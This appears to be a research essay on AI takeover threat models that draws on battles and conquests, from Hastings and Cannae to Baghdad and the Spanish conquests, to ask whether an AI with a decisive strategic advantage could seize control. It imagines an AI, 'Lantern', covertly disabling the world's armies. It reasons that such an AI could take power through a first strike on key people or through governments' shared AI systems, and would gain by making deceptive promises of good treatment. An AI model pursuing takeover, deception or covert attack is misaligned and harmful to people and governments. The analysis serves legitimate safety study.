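The freight system Lantern, from the first section, reveals its superiority and starts turning it into control in a single attack. When it disables the world's armies on 1 September 2042, governments discover that Lantern has had a decisive strategic advantage since 10 June, and they lose the means to resist. The attack doesn't create that advantage. If Lantern had needed to capture a drone factory that day to be strong enough, it wouldn't have had the advantage in June.

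### How well battles predict the results of wars

If the main effect of battles is to reveal strength, a war should become more likely to end as the two sides learn more. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, tested this and related ideas on 379 battles from a US Army dataset, fought between 35 pairs of opponents in wars from 1904 to 1982. Each pair had one last battle, so the fighting between a pair ended after about one battle in eleven.

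Ramsay found that the side ahead in battles was more likely to win the war, but that a single surprising result made less difference than the idea of a decisive battle suggests. He measured surprise by comparing each side's rate of loss in the latest battle with its earlier record. For the most surprising results, the estimated chance that the war would end after the battle rose from about 0.08 to 0.25, so the war would still probably continue. The effect was not statistically significant in his main model, but it became significant when he added each side's rate of loss in the latest battle.

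He points out that luck helps decide any one battle, so a single result shouldn't change a leader's mind very much. Suppose the stronger side wins 70% of battles, and an observer starts with no idea which side is stronger. After one victory, the observer should think there is a 70% chance that the winner is the stronger side. Three victories in a row would raise that to 93%.

The effect of longer fighting is harder to reconcile with Blainey's view. The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 or 40 days of battle, then fell for a long stretch, and rose steeply only at the end of the range, when one side was probably exhausted. Two armies should know more about their relative strength after 200 days of battle than after 40. Ramsay's explanation is that early fighting exposes the states that were bluffing, and they soon make peace. The wars that remain are between opponents who would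 fight even if they knew exactly how strong the other side was. If he is right, showing people that they are weaker won't always make them give in.

The dataset has serious gaps. It mostly covers wars involving Western powers or Israel, and it leaves out naval battles, so its last battle of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 is the land battle of Mukden instead of the destruction of the Russian fleet at Tsushima. It also records which battle came last, but not whether that battle ended the war. Its last battle between the United States and Japan is Okinawa, although the atomic bombings and the Soviet declaration of war came after that battle and before Japan surrendered. Ramsay recoded several doubtful endings of this kind and got the same results.

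The political scientist Eric Min has assembled a larger collection of 1,708 battles fought between 1823 and 2003. In *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, a chapter of his 2025 book on wartime negotiation, he reports that attackers won 67% of the battles and defenders 29%, with the rest inconclusive. Choosing the time and place of a battle clearly helps, but the states that started the wars still won fewer battles than their opponents, 793 to 841. The two world wars supply almost half of the data. In *Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)*, Min (2021) found that new battle results made a negotiated settlement more likely and that stagnation made it less likely. This suggests that governments do learn from battles, which gives Blainey's view some support.

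A state's strength before a war seems to be a good predictor of whether it will win. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and found that military capability was the most powerful and consistent. For individual battles, however, Thornton's *Numerical Advantage*, an informal analysis of 486 battles, found almost no relationship between an army's size and its chance of winning. Numbers may still help in battle. An outnumbered general will usually avoid fighting unless he has better troops, better ground or surprise, so the battles that take place are a biased sample. A state with large reserves can also lose several battles and still win the war.

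### Hastings, 1066

William, duke of Normandy, landed in southern England on 28 September 1066 to claim the English throne. King Harold had defeated a Norwegian invasion in the north three days earlier and had to hurry back. The two armies met near Hastings on 14 October. Their exact sizes are unknown, but a common estimate is about 7,000 men on each side. They fought for most of the day, and the English army broke up after Harold died. Two of his brothers also died in the battle.

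The surviving leaders in London chose the young prince Edgar as king, but he had no army that could stop William from burning and plundering his way around the city. Edgar submitted in December, along with leading earls and bishops. The archbishop of York crowned William on Christmas Day, ten weeks after the battle.

William was now king, but not all of the country obeyed him. Exeter shut its gates against him in 1068. In 1069 northern rebels killed a Norman force at Durham, a Danish fleet came to help them, and together they captured York. William paid the Danes to withdraw, and over the winter his army destroyed crops, animals and villages across the north, causing a terrible famine. Rebels held out at Ely, in the marshes of eastern England, until 1071.

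Hastings was decisive by Creasy's criterion, because English history would have been very different if Harold had won. In Gray's terms, the battle decided the campaign and very nearly the war, but the political settlement took another five years. In the stages used to describe an AI takeover, William's attempt succeeded in 1066 and his consolidation lasted until about 1071.

William didn't have a decisive advantage on the morning of the Battle of Hastings. His army was about as large as Harold's, and England could have raised many more men. If Harold had escaped, he might have gathered another army while William ran short of food. William gained his superiority during the battle, which killed the people who could have organized further resistance. A takeover by AI therefore can't be ruled out just because nobody has a decisive strategic advantage yet. An AI system well short of one might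 still succeed through a lucky first strike on a few essential people or machines.

### Cannae, 216 BC

The Carthaginian general Hannibal had already beaten two Roman armies when he faced a third near Cannae, in southern Italy, on 2 August 216 BC. The Greek historian Polybius puts Hannibal's army at about 50,000 men and the Roman army at about 86,000. Hannibal let the centre of his line fall back as the Romans pushed forward. His African infantry then turned inward from both sides, and his cavalry attacked from behind. Ancient figures for the Roman dead range from about 48,000 to 70,000. Hannibal lost perhaps 6,000 to 8,000.

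Hannibal's victory at Cannae was tactically far greater than William's at Hastings. But Rome refused to discuss peace, raised new legions and generally avoided fighting Hannibal in large battles in Italy. Fifteen years later, after the Romans had invaded Africa and defeated him at Zama, Carthage accepted terms.

Rome could keep fighting partly because it had enormous reserves. Polybius says that in 225 BC more than 770,000 Romans and allies were able to bear arms. If 50,000 died at Cannae, that was about 6.5% of the total, and Hannibal would have needed about fifteen more such victories to use up the rest. The scholar Peter Turchin, quoted on the blog Isegoria, estimates that perhaps a third of Romans of military age were lost, which would still have left two-thirds. His estimate seems too high, because a third of the roughly 273,000 Roman citizens and Campanians Polybius counts would be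 91,000, more than all the dead Polybius reports at Cannae, allies included.

The English also had plenty of men left after Hastings, but they lacked leaders who could bring them together before William reached London. At Cannae one of Rome's two consuls died, along with many senators, but Rome elected new consuls every year, and the Senate went on governing.

Rome's allies mattered just as much. Capua and much of southern Italy went over to Hannibal, but the Latin cities and most of central Italy stayed loyal and kept sending soldiers. Hannibal then had to protect the cities that had joined him, which made it harder to move his army elsewhere. The English, by contrast, had little outside help in 1066. The Danes arrived three years later, and William paid them to leave.

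The defeated also differed in how willing they were to submit. English nobles could hope to keep their lands under William, and submission meant accepting another king, as it had when the Danish conqueror Cnut took the throne fifty years before. Hannibal had no Roman leaders prepared to govern on his behalf, and the Senate refused even to ransom the soldiers he had captured.

An AI system could win a victory like Cannae, disabling the strongest army in the world, and still have dozens of other governments fighting it with computers it hadn't reached and factories it didn't control. Whether they surrendered would depend partly on what they expected the AI to do with them. People may submit if they expect a conqueror to leave them alive, as the English earls did, but they have no reason to if they expect it to kill everyone. An AI that wanted them to surrender would therefore have a strong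 incentive to promise good treatment, whether or not it meant to keep the promise.

### Judging before the fighting and after it

Historians usually call a battle decisive when they already know what followed. Min discusses the German victory at Kiev in 1941, which cost the Soviet Union more than 600,000 soldiers. At the time it was one of the greatest German successes of the war, but it delayed the advance on Moscow and gave Stalin time to strengthen the city's defences. Min calls it a massive strategic loss for Germany, visible only in hindsight, but records it as a German victory because his data are meant to reflect what leaders could see during the war. That judgment is uncertain even in hindsight, since a German army that had gone straight to Moscow would have left a huge Soviet force on its flank.

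The claim that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage is a forecast about a fight that hasn't happened yet, unlike the claim that Hastings was decisive, which is an explanation of something that has already happened.

People easily slip from one use to the other. Suppose that 20 powers each have an advantage that gives them a 90% chance of conquering their neighbours. All of them try, and 18 succeed. Historians might then say that the 18 had a decisive advantage and that the other two were overconfident. Their readers would conclude that a decisive advantage never fails, even though it failed one time in ten. Similarly, if an AI's attempted takeover fails, people will be tempted to say that the AI never had a decisive strategic advantage. No evidence could then show that such an advantage can fail. Saying in advance how high a chance of winning counts as decisive would avoid this problem.

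States have a poor recent record of predicting whether they will win the wars they start. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started wars won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. Assuming that states start wars planning to win, they conclude that miscalculation has come to dominate decisions to go to war. That conclusion may be too harsh, because a state can gain from a war without winning it. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting to defeat it completely, and later recovered the Sinai peninsula by negotiation. A superintelligent AI might judge its chances much better than a government could, but it would be attempting something with no close precedent.

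### Would the holder need a battle?

A party with a decisive strategic advantage is already strong enough that it doesn't need a battle to become stronger. It might still need one to convince other people that it is stronger, or to remove those who refuse to obey.

When everyone can see who is stronger, the stronger side may be able to take control with only a threat. Germany gained that kind of superiority over Czechoslovakia without a battle, at Munich in September 1938, when Britain and France agreed to let it take the border regions that contained the country's main fortifications. The following March, Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president to Berlin and threatened to attack, and Hermann Göring added that his aircraft would bomb Prague. The president signed a surrender in the early hours of 15 March, and German troops occupied the Czech lands that day almost without resistance. Lantern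 couldn't have taken control by threat, because its cyberweapon was covert and had to strike before anyone knew about it.

Some opponents will fight even if they know they will lose. The holder then has to use force, but the battle may be so one-sided that it decides little. At Omdurman in Sudan on 2 September 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 12,000 of its opponents and lost fewer than 50 men. But the Sudanese leader escaped, and his enemies needed more than a year to find and kill him.

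Better technology does not always produce battles like this one. Lead and Gold's *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory* (2004), a blog post on Gray's work, quotes his warning against the idea that a technological lead can deliver decisive victory "more or less to order". Gray was writing about the United States, whose lead over its enemies was large but much smaller than the one Bostrom imagines. His point still applies to an AI system that can defeat any army but needs human workers to keep the power on.

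## What the capture of a capital or ruler achieves

Conquerors have often tried to shorten a war by seizing the ruler a country obeys or the capital it is governed from, as the Spanish did in Mexico and Peru. When this works, a small force can gain control of millions of people. An AI trying to take over the world would benefit greatly from finding a similar target, if one exists.

### How control passes to the captor

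Paris surrendered to the Russian, Prussian and Austrian armies on 31 March 1814. The next day the French Senate set up a provisional government, and on 2 April it deposed Napoleon. He was at Fontainebleau, about 60 kilometres away, with roughly 60,000 men, and wanted to march on the city. On 4 April several of his marshals told him the army would not march, and that night one marshal's corps went over to the allies. Napoleon abdicated unconditionally on 6 April. The allies had captured one city, and the war in France was nearly over. Marshal Soult's army in the south fought one more battle, at Toulouse on 10 April, and agreed to an armistice about a week later.

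Capturing a capital or ruler first changes who gives the orders. Soldiers, judges and tax collectors in the provinces normally act on instructions from the capital. Those instructions stop if the ministers flee or the captor arrests them. The captor can then issue its own through the same offices, and many officials will go on obeying the ministry.

A ruler who stays in office can be more useful to the victors than one who is gone. When the Japanese emperor announced his country's surrender by radio on 15 August 1945, more than three million of his soldiers were overseas and no American army had landed on the main islands. Nearly all of the soldiers laid down their arms. One lieutenant, Hiroo Onoda, didn't believe the news and fought on in the Philippines until 1974, when his former commander flew out to relieve him of duty. The Americans left the emperor on the throne and governed largely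 through Japanese officials.

The captor may also get the treasury and the government's records. The old government then struggles to pay its troops, and the captor knows whom to tax. When rebels took the capital of China's Qin dynasty in 206 BC, according to the ancient historian Sima Qian, most of their officers rushed for the gold and silk, but Xiao He collected the maps and registers. His leader, Liu Bang, who ruled China four years later, learned from them where the people and the strongpoints were.

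Capturing a capital can also confer legitimacy. *Capital Cities in Civil Wars* proposes that other states treat whoever controls the capital as the sovereign authority. Their recognition lets a government borrow money, receive military aid openly and use the country's assets abroad. But since 1945, civil wars have often continued for years after rebels took the capital and won recognition.

Finally, people change their minds about who is going to win. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) studied battles in all conventional wars from 1939 to 2011 and found that soldiers were much more likely to surrender if others had done so recently, even after allowing for the armies' effectiveness and the losses soldiers expected. Soldiers who didn't expect their commanders to punish them were even less likely to keep fighting. When a government loses its capital, everyone sees an example of defeat, and the government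 is less able to punish deserters.

The result is so hard to predict because a small change in one person's willingness to resist can change what many others do. Suppose a country has ten provincial governors. The first will submit as soon as the capital falls, the second once one governor has submitted, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for the other nine. All ten submit. But if the second governor is slightly braver and, like the third, waits for two others, only the first submits and the other nine hold out.

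The collapse can also start in the provinces. On paper, the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital of the final campaign on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul nine days later, after the president had fled. Kabul's fall resulted mostly from decisions that commanders elsewhere had already made.

### Clausewitz's center of gravity

Clausewitz argued in *On War* that to bring down a whole country, an attacker should direct all its force against the country's "center of gravity", a point of power and movement on which everything else depends. He thought this point arises from the relations between the two enemies.

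The center of gravity depends on the enemy. For Alexander the Great and Frederick the Great it was the army, and either man's career would have ended quickly without it. In a country torn by internal disputes it is usually the capital. For a small state that relies on a bigger one it is the protector's army, and for an alliance it is the interests that the members share. In a popular uprising it is the chief leader and public opinion.

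Military writers often describe a center of gravity as a source of strength. Echevarria argues in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* (2003) that this misreads Clausewitz, who meant a focal point that holds the enemy's forces together. His example is Napoleon's campaign of February 1814 against a Prussian army under Blücher and an Austrian one under Schwarzenberg. Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher until he had destroyed his army. Blücher had fewer men than Schwarzenberg, but he was the more enterprising commander, and his advance pulled the Austrians along.

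On Echevarria's reading, an enemy has a center of gravity only if its parts are connected closely enough to act as one. Otherwise a blow to one part will not decisively affect the others, however much damage it does. Striking the richest city or the largest army may therefore achieve little if the rest of the enemy doesn't depend on that city or army.

Clausewitz thought that taking a capital would help to overthrow an enemy if the city was both the centre of the state's power and the seat of its political assemblies and factions, but he considered defeating the enemy's army the surest way to begin. Napoleon occupied Vienna in November 1805, yet Austria made peace only after he won at Austerlitz in December. By 1807 he had conquered nearly all of Prussia, but he still had to beat its Russian ally at Friedland.

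Clausewitz explained in the same way why the fall of Paris decided everything in 1814: almost nothing was left of Napoleon's army. This is only partly right, because the army at Fontainebleau, though far too small to win the war, could have fought for longer, and the marshals' refusal to fight on came after the city fell.

Taking a capital rarely satisfies all the conditions that Clausewitz set for ending a war completely. The winner has to destroy the enemy's forces and occupy the country, which could otherwise raise new ones. It also has to break the enemy's will, by making the government and its allies sign a peace or making the people submit. Until then, the war can break out again from inside the country or with help from abroad. Clausewitz accepted that this can happen even after a peace treaty. But he thought a treaty still helps, because every country has many people who would like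 to stop fighting, and the treaty gives them a reason to stop.

He added that completely disarming the enemy is rare and often unnecessary, since governments also make peace when victory looks unlikely or would require too much sacrifice. An AI that wanted permanent control of the world would have less reason to compromise.

### Moscow, 1812

Napoleon entered Moscow on 14 September 1812, a week after the battle of Borodino. Most of the inhabitants had left, and fires soon destroyed much of the city. He offered to negotiate and waited for Tsar Alexander to reply, but Alexander never did. On 19 October Napoleon began the retreat that destroyed his army.

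Napoleon gained almost nothing by capturing Moscow in 1812. Alexander and his ministers continued to govern from St Petersburg, the capital. The main Russian army was still in the field, with about 120,000 men by Clausewitz's count. Napoleon would have needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers to stay, and he could not have raised them from the territory he held.

Clausewitz, who had served with the Russians in 1812, thought that if Napoleon had also crushed this army, taking Moscow would most probably have brought peace, even though an enormous area remained unconquered. He may have been wrong, because Alexander had told the French ambassador in 1811 that he would sooner withdraw to Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, than give up provinces and sign a peace in his capital. Clausewitz himself asked of the invasion, "how could it succeed if the Russian Emperor would not make peace", unless his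 subjects rebelled. Napoleon had no way to force Alexander to make peace or his subjects to rebel.

### Sedan and Paris, 1870–71

On 2 September 1870 the emperor Napoleon III surrendered with about 100,000 men to the Prussians and their German allies at Sedan. When the Prussian minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, asked him about peace, Napoleon answered that he was a prisoner and that the Prussians would have to talk to the government in Paris. Two days later a crowd in Paris brought down that government, and politicians proclaimed a republic.

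Capturing the emperor therefore removed the one person who might have ordered France to stop fighting. The new Government of National Defence fought on. The Germans surrounded Paris on 19 September, but the minister Léon Gambetta left the city by balloon on 7 October and raised new armies in the provinces. The war continued even after the last large army of the old empire, about 170,000 men, surrendered at Metz on 27 October.

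Paris ran short of food during the winter, and the armies Gambetta had raised failed to relieve it. On 28 January 1871 the government in the city signed an armistice. Gambetta, who was then in Bordeaux, wanted to continue the war, but his colleagues overruled him and he resigned on 6 February. France elected an assembly two days later, and its government agreed to preliminary peace terms on 26 February.

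The Germans had learned that they needed a French government that the French would obey, which is partly why the armistice left time for the election. The new government signed terms that bound the whole country, which the Germans had not been able to get from the captive emperor. Paris then rebelled against that government in March, and French troops retook the city in May.

### Baghdad, 2003

American troops took central Baghdad on 9 April 2003. Saddam Hussein had fled, and no organized successor government continued the war. In that respect the Americans were in a better position than Napoleon in Moscow or the Germans after Sedan.

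American forces captured Baghdad in April 2003 but did not gain a working state. Over the following days, looters wrecked most of the ministries and stole or burned many of the records. In May the American occupation authority barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's party from public employment and dissolved the army, which left hundreds of thousands of trained men without jobs. The officials and officers who might have passed on the Americans' orders had lost their posts, and some of them joined the insurgency.

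The Americans captured Saddam on 13 December 2003, and the violence worsened over the next three years. About 140 American service members had died by 1 May 2003, when President Bush announced the end of major combat operations. By the time the troops left in December 2011, nearly 4,500 had died, about 97% of them after that announcement.

Better decisions might have made the occupation easier, but many Iraqis would still have resisted a foreign army, and groups that Saddam had suppressed would still have competed for power. Insurgents also got fighters, weapons and money from across the borders.

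### When a capital or a ruler is enough

These cases suggest four conditions for taking control of a country through its capital or ruler. Its government must depend on orders from one place or person. The people who carry out those orders must be willing to obey whoever now gives them. There must be no successor government commanding resistance elsewhere, and resisters must have no refuge or supplier outside the captor's reach.

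| Capture | Did officials and commanders obey the captor? | Was a rival government giving orders? | Could resistance continue elsewhere? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, 1812 | No | Yes, in St Petersburg | Yes, with a large army | The captor withdrew |
| Paris, 1814 | Mostly | Napoleon tried, but lost his marshals | Only briefly | Abdication within a week |
| Sedan, 1870 | No | Yes, in Paris | Yes, in most of France | Nearly five more months of war |
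| Paris, 1871 | Mostly | Gambetta objected, then resigned | Yes, with beaten armies | Armistice, then peace |
| Baghdad, 2003 | Few remained to do so | No | Yes, at home and across the borders | Years of insurgency |

Five captures are too few to prove that each condition is necessary. Moscow is especially hard to interpret because nearly everything went wrong there at once. The two captures of 1870–71 are more informative because they involved the same countries and most of the same German commanders. After Sedan, France had a government willing to take over the war, but by the fall of Paris that government wanted to stop. The French had lost several more armies by then, so the change of mind was not independent of the fighting.

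Afghanistan supports the condition about refuge. The Taliban abandoned Kabul in November 2001, and many of their leaders escaped to Pakistan, rebuilt the movement there and returned to power twenty years later. *Civil War Termination* (2013) examines 30 randomly selected civil wars and finds that they commonly ended because one side gained or lost foreign support. It also finds some evidence that changes of government leadership helped to end them.

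Quackenbush (2016) applies statistics to Clausewitz's theory, examining how the outcomes of wars from 1816 to 2007 relate to the capture of the enemy's capital, the destruction of its forces and the removal of its allies from the war. In his view, such losses matter because they help both sides agree about who would win if they kept fighting. This is close to Blainey's view of battles, but here the fall of a city provides the information.

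The effect of capturing a capital is hard to measure because strong attackers are more likely both to take the capital and to win anyway. Suppose 100 strong attackers win 90% of their wars and take the capital in 80%, while 100 weak ones win 30% and take it in 10%. Suppose also that taking the capital does not change either group's chance of winning. Attackers who took the capital would still win 83% of their wars, against 41% for those who didn't. A study has to compare attackers of similar strength before it can attribute any of that difference to the capture.

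### Whether the world has a capital

No city governs the world. The United Nations, headquartered in New York, has 193 member states but commands no national army and collects no taxes from the public. American officials might obey an AI that seized their government, but Chinese or Indian officials would have no reason to.

Clausewitz argued that an attacker can defeat a whole alliance by defeating its leading state if the other members depend on that state. If the members have their own interests and forces, the attacker faces several separate wars. Clausewitz thought that it generally couldn't completely overthrow its enemies in that case, because together they would be much stronger. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage is stronger than everyone else combined, so it could win all of these wars, but it would still have to win each one separately.

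The AI would probably also have to win quickly. Clausewitz warned that conquering one state can bring in new enemies, as when Napoleon's defeat of Prussia in 1806 drew in the full strength of Russia. He also thought that delay usually helps the defeated, because jealousy and fear lead other states to side with them. An AI that took over one country would have revealed its intentions to every other government.

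Nuclear weapons make the problem harder. Nine states have them, under separate commands, and some have planned for the loss of their capitals. Each British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. Somebody who captured London would not control those submarines and might not know the commanders' instructions.

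On the other hand, a single blow can now reach more places at once than any could in Clausewitz's time, because countries share much of their computing and communications. Much of the world's business runs on software and cloud services from a few companies, and undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations in many countries on the same day.

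Yet no government lost command of its army that day, and technicians repaired many of the machines by hand. The accident disabled computers but gave no one control of them. An attacker that only breaks shared systems is in a similar position to the Americans in Baghdad, who had no administration left to rule through.

The world would come much closer to having a single capital that an AI could capture if governments had given the same AI system, or copies of it, the work of their officials and soldiers. Human captors have most often failed because they lacked people who would obey them. A provincial governor can doubt an order, ask who sent it and wait to see what other governors do, but a drone that accepts any command with a valid digital signature will carry it out. Whoever controlled the signatures would therefore control the drones in every country that used them. If the system itself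 were seeking power, it might not have to capture anything, because it would already be carrying out the governments' orders.

The historical cases suggest that today's world is too divided for one seizure to be enough. The captures of Moscow and of Napoleon III did not end their wars because someone beyond the captor's reach could still give orders that others obeyed. Nearly two hundred governments could do so today. Shared networks make it easier to attack many of them at once, but do not give them a single center of gravity. This could change if governments come to depend on the same AI systems, since in all the historical cases every order needed a person to carry it out.

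Lantern, the imaginary freight system, would face the same problem after disabling the world's armies. It leaves the governments in place, so it can still demand their surrender, and those that give in can tell their officials to comply. But the holdouts do not take orders from those governments or need the networks Lantern controls, so they ignore the surrender and Lantern has to defeat them one by one.

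## When Mexico and Peru were conquered

Writers on AI takeover often cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, because in each case a few hundred men arrived in an empire of millions and held its capital within two and a half years. Histories usually date Mexico's conquest to 1521 and Peru's to 1533. The two cases are a good test of the five stages of a takeover. If a decisive advantage has to come before control, the Spaniards should have been strong enough to dominate each empire before they appeared to be running it.

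### Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519, on an expedition that the Spanish governor of Cuba had tried to stop. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, says Cortés had about 500 men, while the historian Bernard Grunberg (2022), in *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, says nearly 600 left Cuba. Cortés's target was the Aztec empire, an alliance of three city-states that took tribute from much of central Mexico. The strongest was Tenochtitlan, the island city of the Mexica people and their ruler, Moctezuma.

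| Date | Event | What the Spaniards held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April 1519 | Cortés lands near present-day Veracruz | A camp on the coast |
| 8 November 1519 | He enters Tenochtitlan as Moctezuma's guest | Lodgings in a palace |
| November 1519 | By the usual account, he takes Moctezuma prisoner | The emperor, and through him the city |
| 30 June – 1 July 1520 | The Mexica drive the Spaniards out | Nothing in Tenochtitlan |
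| Late May 1521 | Cortés and his allies besiege the city | Positions around the lake |
| 13 August 1521 | The last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, surrenders | A ruined capital, among much larger allied armies |
| 1521–1547 | Wars continue in and around the former empire | A growing part of Mexico |

In the spring of 1520 a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés. He left some of his men in Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers and added the survivors to his army. Meanwhile, the men in the city massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and joined his men under siege in the palace. Moctezuma died there, and the Spaniards fled the island city by night with heavy losses.

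Historians disagree about whether Cortés ever ruled through Moctezuma. Matthew Restall, the best-known critic of the traditional story, told Publishers Weekly in *Questioning the Conquest* (2017) that many supposed facts about the meeting of the two men turned out to be 500-year-old inventions. The historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra, in a review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, describes an alternative account in which Moctezuma drew the weakened Spaniards to his capital, lodged them near his zoo and gardens as one more curiosity in his collections, and was never their prisoner or puppet.

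Grunberg replies that many archival documents from witnesses contradict this, and that Restall denies the imprisonment without citing sources. But he agrees with Restall about the speech in which, according to Cortés, Moctezuma submitted to the Spanish king. Grunberg thinks the submission is very probably false. The speech reached Cortés through two translations, from Nahuatl into Maya and from Maya into Spanish, and Cortés wanted to show the king that he had accomplished his mission.

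If Grunberg is right, Cortés had some control for about seven months, as long as the Mexica were willing to obey the captive Moctezuma. Restall instead describes Cortés as a guest who later claimed to have been in charge. In both accounts, Cortés could not make the city obey him once it refused.

### When the Spaniards became strong enough

By the final assault in 1521, according to Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. He also had 16 cannon and 13 boats, which fought some 400 Mexica canoes for control of the lake.

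In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), an article for Oxford University Press, Restall says that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. He adds that the 68 Spaniards the Mexica captured in one battle in late June were about a tenth of the company. That means there were around 700 Spaniards at the time, which is less than 1% of even the lowest estimate of the allied army.

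Almost all of that strength arrived after Cortés had lost the city. In July 1520 he had a few hundred exhausted men and needed shelter. He found it in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Mexica whose warriors had already fought beside him. The Mexica sent envoys there to propose an alliance against the Spaniards, and some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept. If they had prevailed, the expedition would probably have ended that summer. The Spaniards' advantage can hardly have been sufficient, because it depended on what the Tlaxcalan leaders decided.

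Tlaxcala couldn't have beaten the Mexica alone either. In *The Aztec Empire*, a study of Aztec strategy in a student journal, Gardiner explains that Tlaxcala had far fewer warriors, did not train commoners to fight, and would have had to leave its fortifications and supply an army abroad. It could threaten the empire only if the Mexica's subjects defected en masse. The empire was vulnerable to this because it left local rulers in place and relied on their belief that nobody could resist it. In Gardiner's view, Spanish weapons and European disease destroyed that belief. Tenochtitlan was also vulnerable to siege. Its lake was too salty to drink, and the city brought in fresh water and much of its food from the shore, so an enemy who controlled the causeways and the lake could starve it.

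The advantage was still unstable midway through the siege. Restall writes that tens of thousands of the attackers went home after their defeat in late June. They came back in July, when hunger and smallpox had weakened the defenders and forced them to retreat to one district of the island. If a "sufficient" advantage is one that makes victory very likely, the besiegers perhaps gained it in May 1521, lost it at the end of June and regained it in July.

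So in Mexico the Spaniards appeared to be in control in November 1519, about eighteen months before they and their allies had a decisive advantage. Cortés and others assembled that advantage during the campaign, through a coalition in which Spaniards were a tiny minority. According to Restall, the cities best placed to dominate the region when Cuauhtémoc surrendered were Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, a former member of the Aztec alliance. The Spaniards gained an advantage over these two cities only later, as more settlers arrived and epidemics continued to kill the native population.

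Spain arguably had the advantage even if Cortés did not. In *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016), the anthropologist Ross Hassig thinks Spanish expansion into the mainland was in some sense probably inevitable, but questions whether the conquest had to come when it did. Spain needed only one expedition to succeed. If each had an independent 30% chance, four would have given Spain a 76% chance of at least one success. Someone in 1519 could therefore reasonably have predicted that Spain would conquer Mexico but that Cortés would not.

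### Peru

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic had struck it and two brothers, Atahualpa and Huáscar, had been fighting for the throne. Atahualpa, who had just won, agreed to meet the Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca, where they ambushed his retinue and took him hostage.

| Date | Event | What the Spaniards held afterwards |
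|---|---|---|
| 16 November 1532 | Pizarro captures Atahualpa at Cajamarca | The emperor |
| July 1533 | The Spaniards execute Atahualpa | An army in the highlands, with native allies |
| November 1533 | They enter Cuzco, the capital, with the help of the Inca prince Manco | The capital, with Manco as its ruler |
| 1536–1537 | Manco rebels and besieges Cuzco, then retreats | Cuzco and most of the former empire |
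| 1537–1572 | Manco and his sons rule a small state in Vilcabamba | Everything except Vilcabamba and other frontier regions |
| 24 June 1572 | Spaniards and their allies storm the town of Vilcabamba | The last Inca stronghold |
| 24 September 1572 | They behead the last ruler, Tupac Amaru, in Cuzco | No organized Inca state remains |

The Spaniards in Cuzco had even less force than Cortés had in 1521, and governed through Manco because people would obey him. When he turned against them, fewer than 200 Spaniards and their native allies had to hold the city against a vast army. By Kokotajlo's account, Manco wiped out four columns of reinforcements, but he could not take Cuzco, and his followers' loyalty faded.

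It is less clear in Peru than in Mexico that the Spaniards took control before they had a decisive advantage. They never lost Cuzco, so one could argue that they were already strong enough in 1533 and that the siege was an especially dangerous part of consolidation. But they had entered the capital that year with the help of a prince who later tried to kill them all. It seems more accurate to date their advantage to about 1537, when they had survived without him and another Spanish army had returned to Cuzco from Chile.

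Even then the Spaniards couldn't finish the war. *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire*, the opening chapter of a collection of documents on the Inca state, describes two early Spanish raids into Vilcabamba. Both quickly reached Manco's town of Vitcos, and both times he escaped into the forest. Manco raided the road between Cuzco and Lima so often that the Spaniards founded a new town to protect it. In 1544 or 1545, some Spanish fugitives he had sheltered stabbed him to death during a throwing game, hoping the authorities would pardon them.

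His sons fought and negotiated for another generation. In 1566 one of them, Titu Cusi, signed a treaty that accepted Spanish rule and a Spanish overseer, but he stayed in Vilcabamba. A new viceroy ordered the final invasion in 1572 after Inca loyalists killed his envoy. The viceroy wanted to capture Titu Cusi, not knowing that he was already dead. The troops found the town of Vilcabamba burning and empty. They caught Tupac Amaru, the last Inca ruler, in the jungle because he was travelling slowly with his pregnant wife. This was nearly 39 years after the Spaniards reached Cuzco, which had taken them one year from Cajamarca.

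The Spanish might have done it sooner if they had not been fighting each other. Pizarro's side killed his former partner Diego de Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo then led a rebellion against the king in which the viceroy died. Manco survived these wars but never regained the empire, because it stayed under Spanish control whichever side won.

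### Did Spain have a decisive strategic advantage?

A reader called JoshuaFox brought the conquests into the debate about decisive strategic advantage in 2014, in the online reading group on Bostrom's book. In a comment on Grace's summary, he offered the Spanish in America as an example of such an advantage. He wrote that a few hundred men with superior technology had conquered a large empire without resupply, and that this was not a fluke because it had happened at least twice.

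Another reader, SteveG, doubted that the Spaniards' victory clearly showed a decisive advantage, since they had captured or killed the opposing leaders and accidentally brought diseases to which they themselves were immune. He allowed that a full-scale invasion might have succeeded later. JoshuaFox replied that hostage-taking and alliances were among the Spaniards' methods, and asked whether a few hundred men defeating millions didn't show a decisive advantage.

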